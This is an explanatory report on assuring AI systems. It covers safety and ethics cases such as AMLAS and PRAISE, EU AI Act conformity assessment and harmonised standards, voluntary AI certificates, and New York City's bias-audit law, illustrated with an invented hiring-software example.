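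Habli and colleagues describe how AMLAS guided the redesign of a model that recommends treatment for sepsis. The model suggests doses of a drug that raises blood pressure, and sudden changes in dose can be dangerous. On past patient cases, it recommended a large change 35% of the time, whereas the clinicians had made one 3% of the time. The researchers added a penalty for large changes and retrained the model, which reduced the rate to 8%. This shows how developers can turn a clinical danger into a training requirement. But 8% is still more than twice the clinicians' rate, and the comparison doesn't show whether patients would do better.

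AMLAS covers only the component and takes the system's safety requirements as given. If nobody has considered that cyclists also use the crossing, the car can still be dangerous even if the component's safety case is flawless. The method was also designed mainly for models that learn from labelled examples. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) extends it to models that learn by trial and error. However, *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) is not primarily concerned with large language models. For the invented software, AMLAS would therefore suit the ranking model better than the language model that reads the CVs.

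Weighing the evidence takes considerable work. According to *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), a safety case for a component that detects pedestrians for an emergency brake, the AMLAS process produces 34 pieces of safety evidence.

### Joining ethical and safety claims

Porter and colleagues use the same kind of argument to support a broader claim, that the use of a system is ethically acceptable. Their template, PRAISE, defines use as ethically acceptable if the affected people "could not reasonably reject" the decision to deploy the system.

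The people making a case first list the affected groups. For each group, they record the benefits, the remaining risks and the limits on people's control over their own lives, and then they compare the groups. No group may bear only risks, and a group that bears risks for very little benefit should receive compensation. The system must not entrench existing inequalities. Finally, specialists and representatives of the affected groups discuss changes until nobody has to accept an unpalatable compromise. Transparency supports every step because people need the facts to judge the argument.

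Porter and colleagues illustrate this with an imagined robo-taxi service. Passengers gain convenience, but human taxi drivers may lose their jobs, so the city might have to pay for retraining before the service is acceptable. In the invented supermarket example, applicants with unusual CVs have the highest risk of a wrong score and may gain nothing from the software. The chain could have a recruiter read all of these applications. Separate tests of fairness and privacy would not have covered who benefits and who is harmed.

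It is hard to decide which objections are reasonable. A company with good lawyers can make its objections sound more reasonable than a taxi driver's. Porter and colleagues therefore want the most vulnerable groups to have enough representatives, and an independent person, such as an ethicist, to keep the discussion focused. They also admit that psychological harm and limits on autonomy have no settled measures, and they leave open whether the affected groups include the miners who supply the raw materials.

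The BIG argument of Habli and colleagues puts PRAISE, the ethical argument, at the top of a larger structure. BIG stands for balanced (safety alongside other values), integrated (ethical, social and technical claims in one argument) and grounded (in established safety practice). An argument about the safety of the whole system, including its users, sits below PRAISE. Arguments about the models sit below that, using AMLAS for a model with a specific purpose and a separate template for general-purpose models.

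One of their examples is a satellite that detects wildfires. It must detect 95% of the active fires that its instrument captures, because a missed fire delays help. It also may not raise more false alarms than the current service, which averages 52 a month, because crews sent to a false alarm may be unavailable for a real fire. An engineer who makes the detector more sensitive can see from the argument that this limit on false alarms is at risk.

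The links would also help the invented supplier, whose case for the ranking model depends on the claim that the language model ignores instructions hidden in CVs. If the language model's maker releases a new version, the supplier can use the links to trace which claims need new evidence. The BIG argument is mainly a plan for now, and Habli and colleagues call for more case studies of real AI systems.

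### A short case for the invented software

The top claim is that the chain can use the software to rank applications without unfairly costing suitable people a job. A full case would need many supporting claims, including several on fairness, but two are enough to show how it works:

| Part of the case | Reading CVs | Human oversight |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | The software misreads the highest qualification in fewer than 1% of applications | Recruiters correct at least 80% of wrongly low scores |
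| Context | CVs in German for till, warehouse and delivery jobs | Trained recruiters working at their normal pace |
| Evidence | Two mistakes in 628 randomly chosen applications, and none in 299 with certificates from outside the EU | Recruiters corrected 5 of 20 planted errors |
| Recorded doubt | The language model's maker may change it | Recruiters may do worse when errors are rarer |
| Finding | The claim holds | The claim fails |

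Twenty errors is a small sample, but the true rate for the second claim is still probably below 50%. The success of the first claim doesn't make up for this, because the software can read a CV perfectly and still give it the wrong score. The top claim therefore fails, and the chain should not use the software to rank applications.

The chain might still use the software in a more limited way. When other recruiters judged the same 20 applicants without seeing any scores, they recognised 16 as suitable. The chain could therefore have recruiters read every application and decide before they see a score. The software would then flag rejected applicants with high scores, and a recruiter would look at them again. A low score could no longer prevent anyone from being invited. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) has a category for claims that, like the one about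 this limited use, hold only under stated constraints.

The chain needs to justify the restriction separately. If the software gives high scores to men more often than to equally suitable women, men will get more second chances. A result of 16 out of 20 also comes from too small a sample to rely on, so the chain has to test the new procedure before introducing it. Recruiters would save no time, and the chain may reasonably decide the software is no longer worth its price.

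### Why a single trust score can mislead

*Bridging Ethical Principles and Algorithmic Methods* (Papademas, Ziouvelou and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to calculate a score, which is quicker to read than an argument and is meant to be less subjective than a company's answers to a checklist. The method turns the EU expert group's seven requirements and their components into a network, then applies PageRank and TrustRank, two algorithms for ranking web pages.

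PageRank gives a page a high score if other pages with high scores link to it. Its standard formula is

PR(i) = (1 − d) / N + d × Σ PR(j) / L(j)

Here N is the number of pages, the sum covers every page j that links to page i, and L(j) is the number of links on page j. The constant d, usually 0.85, sets how much the links count. TrustRank is similar, but trust starts from a few pages that people have checked and spreads through the links.

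The calculation is repeatable, but someone has to decide which components to include in the network and how to link them. These decisions can be as subjective as the answers to a checklist, and an outsider may find them harder to challenge. Standard PageRank also divides a fixed total among the items it ranks, so it can show which components are central to the network but not whether any of them is good enough. Papademas and colleagues describe their analysis as exploratory.

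Any single score can also hide a serious fault. Suppose an assessor gives two invented products marks out of 100:

| Area | Product A | Product B |
|---|---|---|
| Fairness | 92 | 79 |
| Autonomy and control | 25 | 79 |
| Transparency | 93 | 79 |
| Reliability | 98 | 79 |
| Safety and security | 92 | 79 |
| Data protection | 92 | 79 |
| Average | 82 | 79 |

Product A has the better average, although recruiters using it correct only 25% of wrongly low scores. Under the catalogue's rules, a single unacceptable risk would disqualify it. A minimum mark for each area would help, but an area's mark can also be an average and hide a weakness. For example, the recruiters in the planted-error test also corrected 85% of wrongly high scores. If the assessor had combined the two kinds of error, Product A would have scored 55 for autonomy and control, and its overall average would have been 87.

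Scores can help to compare versions of one product or decide what to examine first. But the chain should not base its verdict on a score unless it also has access to the findings behind that score.

### Seeking only evidence that confirms the claim

People who write an assurance case know their conclusion before they collect the evidence. They may therefore look for evidence that supports it and explain away the rest, which is known as confirmation bias. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, criticizes safety cases for this reason. In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), she argues that engineers should try to show that a system is unsafe, because the value of safety analysis comes from looking for flaws.

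The loss of a British military aircraft shows how badly a safety case can go wrong. On 2 September 2006, a Nimrod caught fire in mid-air over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, and a Ministry of Defence team had drawn up the aircraft's safety case. *The Nimrod Review* (Haddon-Cave, 2009) found that it was full of errors and had missed the key dangers. According to the extracts in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*, it had taken nearly four years and more than £400,000 to produce. The people involved widely assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years.

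The case even had an independent adviser, the company QinetiQ, so bringing in an outsider is not enough if they share the same assumption.

Habli, Alexander and Hawkins defend safety cases and reject the criticism that engineers write them only at the end of development, but they consider the risk of confirmation bias credible. Ladkin (2014), in the mailing-list thread *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits*, asked why, if the bias is such a big problem, it doesn't also affect the engineers who approve civil aircraft designs on behalf of the US regulator. His question became less persuasive after two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019 and a congressional committee criticised the regulator for delegating too much to Boeing's own employees. But these events also suggest that the bias isn't limited to safety cases.

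Critics and defenders have proposed several remedies. Haddon-Cave (2017) recalls that his review recommended the name "Risk Cases" to shift attention from proving safety to finding dangers. Changing the name is easy, but people can fill in a risk case just as thoughtlessly. Confidence arguments help more because authors have to defend their weak points, though they still choose which ones to defend.

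John Goodenough and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University developed a method called eliminative argumentation. The people preparing the case list reasons why each claim could be false and try to rule them out one by one. Any reason they can't rule out stays in the case as a doubt. For the claim about reading CVs, one such reason is that all the test files came from the chain's own website, while some applicants send photographs of their CVs by phone. The chain could also give a second team two weeks to look for faults in the case and reward the team for each serious one it finds.

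There is little evidence on how well any of this works. Habli and colleagues acknowledge that organisations adopt safety cases because the method seems sensible, and that studies have not conclusively shown that it improves safety. Researchers could compare ordinary and eliminative assurance cases by planting the same faults in several copies of an AI application, having different teams write each kind of case, and counting how many faults each team finds.

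## How conformity is assessed under the EU AI Act

The AI Act requires a high-risk system to undergo a conformity assessment before it goes on the EU market, even if the provider already has a sound assurance case. The assessment has to show that the system meets the Act's requirements on risk management, training and test data, technical documentation, logs, instructions for deployers, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The provider must also have a quality management system, meaning documented procedures for designing, testing, releasing and monitoring its products.

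For most of the uses on the Act's high-risk list, including hiring, the provider carries out the assessment alone.

### Which system takes which route

Article 43 of the Act sets the conformity assessment procedure for each kind of high-risk system. A notified body is an organisation that a state has designated to carry out outside assessments.

| High-risk system | Procedure | Who assesses |
|---|---|---|
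| Listed uses other than biometrics: critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration and justice | Internal control (Annex VI) | The provider |
| Biometrics, if the provider has fully applied harmonised standards | Annex VI or Annex VII, as the provider chooses | The provider or a notified body |
| All other high-risk biometrics | Review of quality management and technical documentation (Annex VII) | A notified body |
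| AI in medical devices, lifts, toys and other products under eleven EU product laws | The procedure in the product law, with additions from Annex VII | Usually a notified body |
| AI in cars, aircraft, machinery and some other products | The product law alone, once the EU has added AI requirements to it | Depends on the product law |

High-risk biometric systems identify people at a distance, sort them by sensitive traits or infer their emotions. Their providers can choose to assess the systems themselves, a procedure called internal control, only if they follow harmonised standards for all the requirements. These are European standards written at the Commission's request, and the EU has so far recognised only one for the AI Act, on quality management. Unless the Commission issues its own rules for the remaining requirements, called common specifications, these providers will need an assessment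 by an outside organisation, called a notified body. If police, immigration or asylum authorities will use the system, the market surveillance authority does this assessment instead.

A notified body will normally check an AI component that keeps a lift from moving with its doors open, but not software that marks school exams or ranks job applicants. According to the Act's preamble, this is because professional certifiers have more experience with product safety and the listed uses involve different risks. The preamble presents this limit on outside assessment as a choice for an initial phase, and the Commission can extend Annex VII to the other listed uses without a new law. The lack of experienced certifiers is a real problem, but certifiers will gain little experience with hiring software if nobody is required to have it assessed by them.

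### When the duties begin

Most of the requirements for high-risk systems were due to apply on 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus on AI (Regulation (EU) 2026/1744), published on 24 July 2026, postponed them because neither the standards nor the national authorities were ready. The requirements now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. Both dates are fixed, so they will not move automatically if the standards are late again.

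Systems already on the market are exempt until their design changes significantly. A provider that has lawfully sold or put into service just one unit of a type and model before the deadline can keep selling that model without a conformity assessment, as long as the design stays unchanged. Providers therefore have a reason to release products in November 2027 that they might otherwise have tested for longer. Buyers should ask for the date of the first sale, because two similar products on sale in 2029 could be supported by very different evidence.

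Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if nobody has changed them. A city council and the invented supermarket chain could therefore be using identical old software under different rules.

### The invented software under Annex VI

Suppose the supplier of the ranking software sells a new version from January 2028 only for the more limited use, in which recruiters decide first and the software then flags rejected applicants with high scores. This version still predicts how well people will do a job, so it is high-risk and the supplier has to follow Annex VI.

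The supplier first verifies that its quality management system has all 13 elements listed in Article 17. These include procedures for testing, managing data, reporting serious incidents and communicating with authorities.

It then compares the technical documentation with each of the Act's requirements. This documentation describes the software's intended purpose, design, training data, tests and known risks. The test in which the software misread two qualifications in 628 applications would count as evidence for the accuracy requirement. The supplier would need new evidence for the human oversight requirement, because recruiters now work with the software differently.

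Finally, the supplier checks that the way it developed the software and its plan for monitoring the software in use both match the documentation.

Annex VI does not specify how many cases to test or what error rate is too high. A supplier that had tested the software on 50 tidy CVs could complete the procedure if it considered that enough. A market surveillance authority could later disagree and demand the documentation, but only if it had a reason to look at this product among many others.

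After the assessment, the supplier has three formalities to complete:

- **Declaration of conformity.** The supplier states on its sole responsibility that the software complies with the AI Act and, since it handles personal data, with data protection law. It names any harmonised standards it has used and keeps the declaration for ten years.
- **CE marking.** Because the supplier delivers the software online, the marking can be digital, for example on the login screen. After an Annex VII assessment, the notified body's number would follow the letters "CE". Here there is no number, because nobody outside the company took part.
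- **Registration.** The supplier enters the software in an EU database before the first sale. The entry gives the intended purpose, a short description of the data and logic, the countries where the software is available, the declaration and the instructions for use.

The supermarket chain doesn't have to register its own use, but a public authority using the same software would.

A rejected applicant or a journalist can look up the public part of the entry, but it does not include the test reports. The chain has no automatic right to the full technical documentation. The instructions for use must state the software's accuracy and the metrics the supplier used, but the chain could not learn from a single accuracy figure how the supplier chose its test cases. The chain should therefore write access to the test reports into the contract.

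A provider that breaks these rules can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is the lower of the two. The CE marking does not protect the provider from liability. Jacobs and colleagues warn that in many cases a completed conformity assessment does not prove that a system meets all mandatory safety requirements.

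### What a notified body examines

Under Annex VII, the provider applies to a notified body, which first checks the provider's quality management system against Article 17. The notified body then studies the AI system's technical documentation and, where necessary, gets access to the training and test data. If the provider's own tests don't satisfy it, the notified body has to carry out adequate tests itself. It can also demand access to the trained model, including its parameters, but only after other reasonable ways of checking have failed.

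If the training data do not meet the requirements, the provider has to retrain the system before applying again. If the system meets all the requirements, the notified body issues a certificate. It then audits the provider periodically and may test the system again during these audits. Annex VI does not provide for such audits.

An organisation that wants to become a notified body can prove its competence through accreditation, in which a national accreditation body checks it against an international standard. Jacobs and colleagues report that the European association of accreditation bodies prefers EN ISO/IEC 17065 for Annex VII. This standard is for organisations that certify products, and it suits the Annex VII procedure, which examines a system as well as a company. Some product laws instead rely on a standard for auditors of management systems, but those auditors must also prove that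 they know the product.

Jacobs and colleagues conclude that these requirements for assessors are well suited to AI. All four work for the German Accreditation Body, which accredits such organisations, so they are not neutral on this point. Their conclusion is also about the requirements as written, and there is little practical experience yet of how well notified bodies can assess AI.

The list of what a notified body may assess has eleven codes for product laws and three for biometrics, as well as codes for technologies such as generative AI. It has none for hiring software, because providers of that software don't need a notified body. If a supplier advertised its ranking software as "assessed by a notified body under the AI Act", the chain should ask which procedure the supplier meant. A voluntary certificate may be worth having, but it is not part of the legal procedure.

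The Commission's AI Office is responsible for the outside assessment of some systems, mainly biometric ones built on a general-purpose model from the same provider. It has to delegate these assessments to notified bodies, and the provider pays for them.

### AI inside regulated products

EU product laws mostly base their assessment procedures on eight standard modules, labelled A to H. In Module B, a notified body examines the design and usually a sample of the product. In Module C, the manufacturer ensures that its products match that sample. In Module H, a notified body approves and monitors the manufacturer's quality system instead. Medical devices have their own procedures.

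The AI Act uses these procedures so that manufacturers do not need two separate assessments. An AI system counts as high-risk if it is a product or a safety component of one, and the product law requires an outside assessment. In 2026, the European Parliament and Council narrowed the definition of a safety component. A component counts if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health and safety, or if its failure would endanger people or property. Software that only improves convenience, efficiency or the quality of non-safety features, such as a program that checks car doors for cosmetic dents, does not count.

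Jacobs and colleagues compared all the procedures that the product laws allow with the one in Annex VII. The closest equivalent, a stricter version of Module H in which the notified body also examines the design, is available only for lifts and cableways. Many other products can be assessed under Modules B and C, which do not require an audit of the quality management system. Under the original AI Act, a notified body could therefore approve an AI system in such a product without checking how the manufacturer would handle changes in the system's behaviour. A single inspection is weak evidence that a system conforms if the system keeps learning or its behaviour is hard to predict.

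The Commission proposed to correct this by adding a review of the quality management system, but its proposal would also delete the Act's extra checks of the technical documentation. Jacobs and colleagues objected that a product assessed under Module H alone could then pass without anyone having to test the AI system itself.

The final text of Article 43(3) avoids both problems. It keeps the documentation checks, including the notified body's duty to run its own tests where the provider's are inadequate. It adds the review of quality management and the periodic audits from Annex VII. Manufacturers can include the AI procedures in the quality system they already have for their product.

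### What the amendment left open

The treatment of custom-made medical devices, which a manufacturer makes for one particular patient following a written prescription, has not changed. Except for certain implants, these devices do not need an outside assessment, even when they belong to a high-risk class. The AI Act's classification depends on that assessment, so an AI system in a device exempt from it is not high-risk under the Act and does not have to meet the requirements for high-risk systems.

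Jacobs and colleagues give the example of custom-made software for diagnosis or treatment, where a wrong decision could kill the patient. They call the gap a failure of legislative design that needs urgent correction. The definition of "custom-made" is narrow, and medical device law still applies, so the gap may affect few products. But AI makes it easier to tailor treatment to one person, so the number could grow.

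Under most product laws, whether a product needs an outside assessment does not depend on whether it contains AI. Adding an AI system may make a product much more dangerous, but if the product law lets the manufacturer assess it alone, the system is not classified as high-risk. The amendment gives the Commission a new power to limit the AI Act's requirements where a product law already offers equal protection, but no matching power to add requirements where a product law offers too little.

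Some product laws let manufacturers skip the outside assessment if they follow harmonised standards. Jacobs and colleagues argue that the AI Act still classifies the AI system as high-risk in these cases, although a strict reading suggests otherwise because the product law does not *require* an outside assessment. The Act allows manufacturers to skip the assessment only if they also follow standards for all the AI requirements, and this condition would be pointless if the system were not high-risk. The Act's final text supports their interpretation, since it explicitly refers to high-risk systems in products whose manufacturers rely on standards.

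For example, a toy may contain an AI system that switches off an overheating battery. The manufacturer might normally carry out the toy's assessment itself by following the toy standards. From August 2028, it could do so only if standards or common specifications also covered every AI requirement. The final text does not specify who would then review the manufacturer's quality management, because the points it uses from Annex VII are written for assessments that involve a notified body.

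The European Parliament and Council have moved machinery to the group of products, such as cars and aircraft, to which the AI Act's requirements do not apply directly. The Commission must instead add equivalent AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation, and they must apply by 2 August 2028. According to Jacobs and colleagues, the Machinery Regulation already requires an outside assessment for safety functions that use self-evolving machine learning. An assessor examining a robot arm that stops when a worker comes near should therefore start with that regulation. If the arm's model does not change its behaviour after training, the assessor will have to check whether the requirement for an outside assessment covers it.

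Notified bodies that already assess products may also assess the AI in them if an authority has checked their independence and their competence in AI. They must apply for designation under the AI Act by late January 2028.

### How harmonised standards help a provider

The Act requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy but does not define it. A harmonised standard can describe in more detail what a provider should do. Once the Commission has cited the standard in the Official Journal, a provider that follows it has a presumption of conformity. Authorities must then assume that the system meets the requirements the standard covers, unless they find evidence to the contrary. Providers may use other methods but must show that these work.

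In May 2023, the Commission asked the European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC to write standards for high-risk AI. They missed the April 2025 deadline and then a second one in August 2025, according to *AI Act*, a briefing by European Parliament Research.

The first standard to appear in the Official Journal is EN 18286, on quality management. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* dates its recognition to 14 October 2026, when the Commission's Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274 took effect. The standard sets out how organisations that provide AI systems, in any sector, can define, implement and maintain a quality management system (CEN-CENELEC, *EN 18286 in the Spotlight*, 2026).

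The presumption therefore covers the procedures that Article 17 requires, not the accuracy or fairness of a particular system. A company could follow EN 18286 perfectly and still sell software that misreads a fifth of foreign certificates. A provider should also read the Commission decision that cites the standard, because the Commission can exclude parts of the standard there.

European Parliament Research reported on 21 October 2026 that the other standards were still under development. These include drafts on risk management, bias, dataset quality, human oversight and conformity assessment. Providers can use the drafts as guidance, but following them does not create a presumption of conformity, and they may still change.

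EN 18286 was approved in June 2026 and cited in the Official Journal about four months later. At that pace, CEN and CENELEC would have to approve the remaining standards by the end of July 2027 for the Commission to cite them before the requirements start to apply to hiring software. Providers would then have almost no time to put them into practice. Instead of waiting, the invented supplier should follow EN 18286 now and justify its methods for accuracy, data and oversight itself, then compare them with the remaining standards when they appear.

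### Can one standard fit every sector?

Standards make suppliers easier to compare, for example by having them measure accuracy in the same way, and save small companies from inventing their own test methods. CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* presents the view of the consumer organisation ANEC, which expects EN 18286 to give people stronger protection against unsafe, unfair or misleading AI. ANEC is hardly impartial, since it helped to draft the standard, but an auditor can at least check a written procedure.

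The main technical objection is that a general standard cannot specify how well a particular system must perform. Suppose a standard allowed every high-risk system to miss at most 5% of the cases it should detect. A car that overlooked one pedestrian in 20 would pass, while a hospital's sepsis alarm set to catch 60% of cases would fail, although it might still save lives.

A general standard could still require every provider to set its threshold before testing, report the margin of error and give separate results for the groups most at risk. The invented supplier would then have to disclose that it had tested only nine foreign certificates. It could still choose a bad threshold, but the chain would notice this more easily.

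Setting thresholds requires people who know the sector. The European Parliament and Council have told the Commission to request standards that help manufacturers comply with both the AI Act and the law covering their products. These standards may set suitable limits for medical devices or lifts. Sector standards would help most in hiring, education and public benefits, where there is no product law to build on and providers assess themselves, but the instruction does not cover these uses.

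### Who decides questions of rights

The other objection is about who writes the standards. CEN and CENELEC are private organisations, and they do much of the work in their joint technical committee on AI, JTC 21. The European Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman opens inquiry concerning the development of EU standards for artificial intelligence* notes that, beyond technical matters, the two organisations have to make discretionary choices about how high-risk systems should protect fundamental rights.

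Bias is a good example, because the common measures of fairness can conflict. If the standard on bias required every provider to equalise the miss rate, JTC 21 would have settled a question on which reasonable people disagree, for the whole EU and without a vote in any parliament. If the standard only required providers to choose a measure and give reasons, each company would decide for itself.

The campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory complained about the EU's process for setting AI standards in July 2025. According to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU’s AI standards process faces probe*, the group objected that the standards bodies did not have to disclose who was working on the standards and did not publish minutes of their meetings. It also argued that the Commission had failed to ensure balanced representation of interests.

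The Commission replied that participants share the minutes and the member list among themselves, and it cited data protection and copyright as reasons for not publishing the minutes. The European Ombudsman then asked which departments would review the finished standards, what criteria they would use, and whether the Commission had the necessary expertise. These questions are fair because the Commission's review is the main public check before a standard gains legal effect.

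On 25 November 2026, the European Ombudsman (2026) closed the case without finding maladministration, because the Commission had taken concrete steps. But in a letter, the Ombudsman wrote that important issues remained, particularly the transparency of the process. Two days later, the Ombudsman announced in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) that it had asked the Commission for more openness.

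There is a strong case for drafting standards openly. In 2024, the EU's Court of Justice confirmed that harmonised standards are part of EU law and annulled the Commission's refusal to give access to four of them, three on toys and one on the release of nickel. People can normally find out who proposed a law and what the arguments were, and they should be able to do the same for a standard that sets out how a company tests hiring software for discrimination. Names could be left out for good privacy reasons, as long as the minutes listed the organisations that took part.

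Without standards, these decisions would still not return to parliament. For hiring software, each supplier would make them alone under Annex VI, and rejected applicants would know even less about how it made them. The Commission could instead write common specifications, with scrutiny from the member states, but only under certain conditions, such as when the standards are late or inadequate. Consumer groups and trade unions can also take part in drafting standards, although only the national standards bodies vote on the final text. The right to attend meetings is of little use to groups without the money and technical staff to follow them for years.

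## Independent audits, certificates and quality labels

The AI Act lets suppliers of hiring software assess themselves, so when an outside body vouches for such software, it is usually because the supplier asked it to. Suppose the supplier of the invented ranking software advertises its more limited version, which flags rejected applicants for a second look, as "independently certified trustworthy AI". The supermarket chain can find out what this means by asking seven questions:

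| Question | Weak answer | Useful answer |
|---|---|---|
| What did the assessor examine? | "Our AI" | The software, and recruiters working with its flags |
| Which version and use? | "Our hiring products" | Version 4.2, for till, warehouse and delivery jobs in Germany |
| Against which criteria? | "Recognised principles" | 24 criteria with thresholds, attached to the report |
| With what access? | "Full cooperation" | Unlimited queries, the ranking model's parameters and the supplier's test records |
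| Who did the work? | "Independent experts" | A named laboratory that has never worked on the software |
| Who paid? | No answer | The supplier, with a fixed fee due before the result |
| Until when does it hold? | "Certified in 2028" | Until the next yearly retraining |

Good answers to the remaining questions hardly matter if the assessor examined something other than the product on offer. The chain should therefore ask for the full report as well as the certificate. The supplier may have good reasons to black out parts of the report, such as descriptions of attacks that still work, but the scope, criteria and results should stay readable.

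### ISO/IEC 42001: a certificate for the organisation

ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC 42001 in 2023. It sets requirements for an AI management system, the policies, responsibilities and routines an organisation uses to control its work with AI. The organisation has to assess risks, consider how its systems could affect people, audit itself and correct the problems it finds. An outside certifier interviews staff and reads records to check whether the organisation does these things.

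A certificate is therefore evidence that the supplier has, for example, a working routine for dealing with risks, but not that the ranking software is accurate or fair, because the standard sets no limits on error rates or differences between groups. In the earlier test, recruiters corrected only five of 20 wrongly low scores. A supplier could record that result, plan an improvement and still meet the standard.

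The organisation also chooses which parts of its business the certificate covers. If the scope line reads "development of payroll software, Munich office", the certificate does not cover ranking software developed in Berlin.

ISO/IEC 42006, which followed in 2025, sets requirements for the certifiers, including what their auditors have to know about AI. A supplier can't hold a certificate under it, but a buyer can ask whether a national accreditation body has checked the certifier against it. Certificates normally run for three years with a smaller audit each year, so the buyer should also ask for the date of the latest audit.

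### Two schemes that certify AI products

IEEE, a professional association of engineers, can certify a single product through its CertifAIEd scheme. Trained assessors examine the product for accountability, transparency, algorithmic bias and privacy. This is closer to what the chain needs, but the assessment omits much of reliability and security. IEEE also certifies people under the same name, so if a brochure mentions only "IEEE CertifAIEd", the chain should check whether the certificate belongs to the software or to an employee.

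*Closing the AI Trust Gap* rates ten instruments for AI governance based on their public documents. Both ISO/IEC 42001 and CertifAIEd rate as strong on assurance. CertifAIEd scores higher on measurement and ISO/IEC 42001 scores higher on covering a system's whole life, so a supplier with both could demonstrate more than a supplier with only one.

The Austrian research centre Know Center awards its own seal. Its guideline *Trustworthy AI*, which has applied since 1 April 2026, sets two conditions. First, Know Center assesses the system during the research or prototype phase, using criteria that range from data protection, fairness and human oversight to economic viability and "digital humanism". Second, the applicant submits a plan for monitoring itself at set intervals and confirms that it is following the plan. The applicant must keep the results for five years, but the guideline doesn't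 require it to send them to Know Center.

The seal therefore shows that Know Center was satisfied with an early version and that the holder reports having checked it since, but not that an outsider has tested the version on sale. The criteria are also too broad to show what the applicant had to achieve. On fairness, for example, the guideline requires a "sound understanding" of bias in the data and the application but sets no measure or threshold. Some criteria, such as the requirement that the research take place in Europe, have little to do with how a system treats people.

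The seal is valid for 24 months. Know Center has discretion over who gets it and can revoke it. The chain could take the seal as a sign that a supplier considered these subjects early, when changes are cheapest, but it would still need test results for the finished software.

### AI Verify: a report without a verdict

AI Verify is a testing framework that Singapore's government launched in 2022. A company answers questions about its procedures, runs software tests for fairness, explainability and robustness, and receives a report on the results. The framework doesn't set a minimum ethical standard, so a system can't pass or fail.

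A company can also do all of this without outside help. "Tested with AI Verify" shows which tools a company used, but not how well the software performed or whether an independent party took part. The test report can be very useful to a buyer, particularly if an outside firm ran the tests, as in the AI Verify Foundation's 2025 pilot.

### New York City's compulsory bias audits

Suppliers that expect a bad result can avoid voluntary schemes. New York City has instead enforced, since July 2023, the first law to require bias audits of commercial hiring software. The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) allows employers to screen applicants with an automated tool only if an independent auditor has examined it for bias within the past year and the employer has published a summary of the results. Employers must also tell applicants who live in the city at least ten business days in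 advance. The fine is up to $500 for a first violation and between $500 and $1,500 for later ones, and each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation.

The city's 2023 rules set out the calculation. If a tool selects people, the auditor divides each category's selection rate by the highest category's rate. If the tool gives scores, the auditor instead uses the share of each category that scores above the median of the whole sample. The auditor does this for sex, for race and ethnicity, and for combinations such as Black women.

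An audit that counts how many men and women score above the median can miss a large difference among the highest scores. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply through the invented software, and 510 of the men and 490 of the women score above the median. The audit would report a ratio of 490 / 510 = 0.96. But if recruiters look only at the 200 highest scores, and 150 of those belong to men and 50 to women, a woman is only a third as likely as a man to have a recruiter see her application.

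Small groups cause the opposite problem. The city illustrates its rules with a sample of 168 people, including four women from the Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander category. Two of them score above the median, which gives a ratio of 0.67. If one more did, the ratio would be 1.00. Auditors may leave out a category that makes up less than 2% of the data, but four out of 168 is just above that limit. The rules don't require a margin of error.

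The law does not require an audit for age or disability bias, or a check of whether the scores predict anything. It also sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a very poor result and keep using the tool without breaking this law, though other laws against discrimination still apply.

The categories come from a federal form on workers' race and sex. The US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission has voted to stop requiring that form, so disputes may arise about which categories an audit has to cover.

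### Why so few employers posted an audit

For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 students look for the results in autumn 2023. The students spent up to 30 minutes on each employer, about as long as a determined applicant might. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants among 391 employers. Of the 267 employers with open jobs in the city, 14 had posted an audit. Most of the employers came from a list of those that had hired Cornell University graduates, so the figures may differ for employers such as supermarkets.

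It would be easy to conclude that about 95% of employers broke the law, but the study can't show that. The law covers a tool only if it substantially assists or replaces human judgement, and the city's rules define this narrowly. The employer must

- rely on the tool's output alone,
- give the output more weight than any other criterion, or
- use it to overrule conclusions from other factors, including a person's decision.

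The law applies to an employer that gives the software's score a weight of 40% and the interview and work experience 30% each, but not to one that uses the same software and weights all three equally, even though the same people may lose their chance of a job. The limited version of the invented software is harder to classify because a flag can lead to a different decision about a rejected applicant, but the recruiter makes that decision. The chain's lawyers could argue that the law doesn't apply, and no applicant would be able to contradict them.

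Wright and colleagues call the result "null compliance". When outsiders find no audit, they can't tell whether the employer is breaking the law, uses no such tool or has decided that its tool isn't covered. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' emails, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. One employer published an audit with a long disclaimer that the law didn't cover its tool.

This discretion may also have affected the published results. Only nine of 386 ratios were below the four-fifths threshold of 0.8. But auditors told researchers in a companion study that many tools on the market fall below it, and several of them had clients who paid for an audit and then didn't post it. Those clients may have had a financial reason, since publishing a low ratio gives evidence to anyone who sues for discrimination, and a lawsuit can cost far more than the fines. The researchers calculate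 that the fines come to at most $547,500 a year. Wright and colleagues can't prove that employers held back bad results, but their data are what one would expect if they had.

The published audits also left out a fifth of the ratios because the groups were below the 2% limit. Most of the missing ratios were for indigenous groups.

### What the State Comptroller found

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law, mainly by responding to complaints. In June 2025, its commissioner at the time told the city council that the department was not an expert in AI or discrimination, had received no new resources for this work, and had received few complaints (Mayuga, 2025, *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*). Hoodline (2026) reports that there were two complaints in the period examined by the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief financial watchdog.

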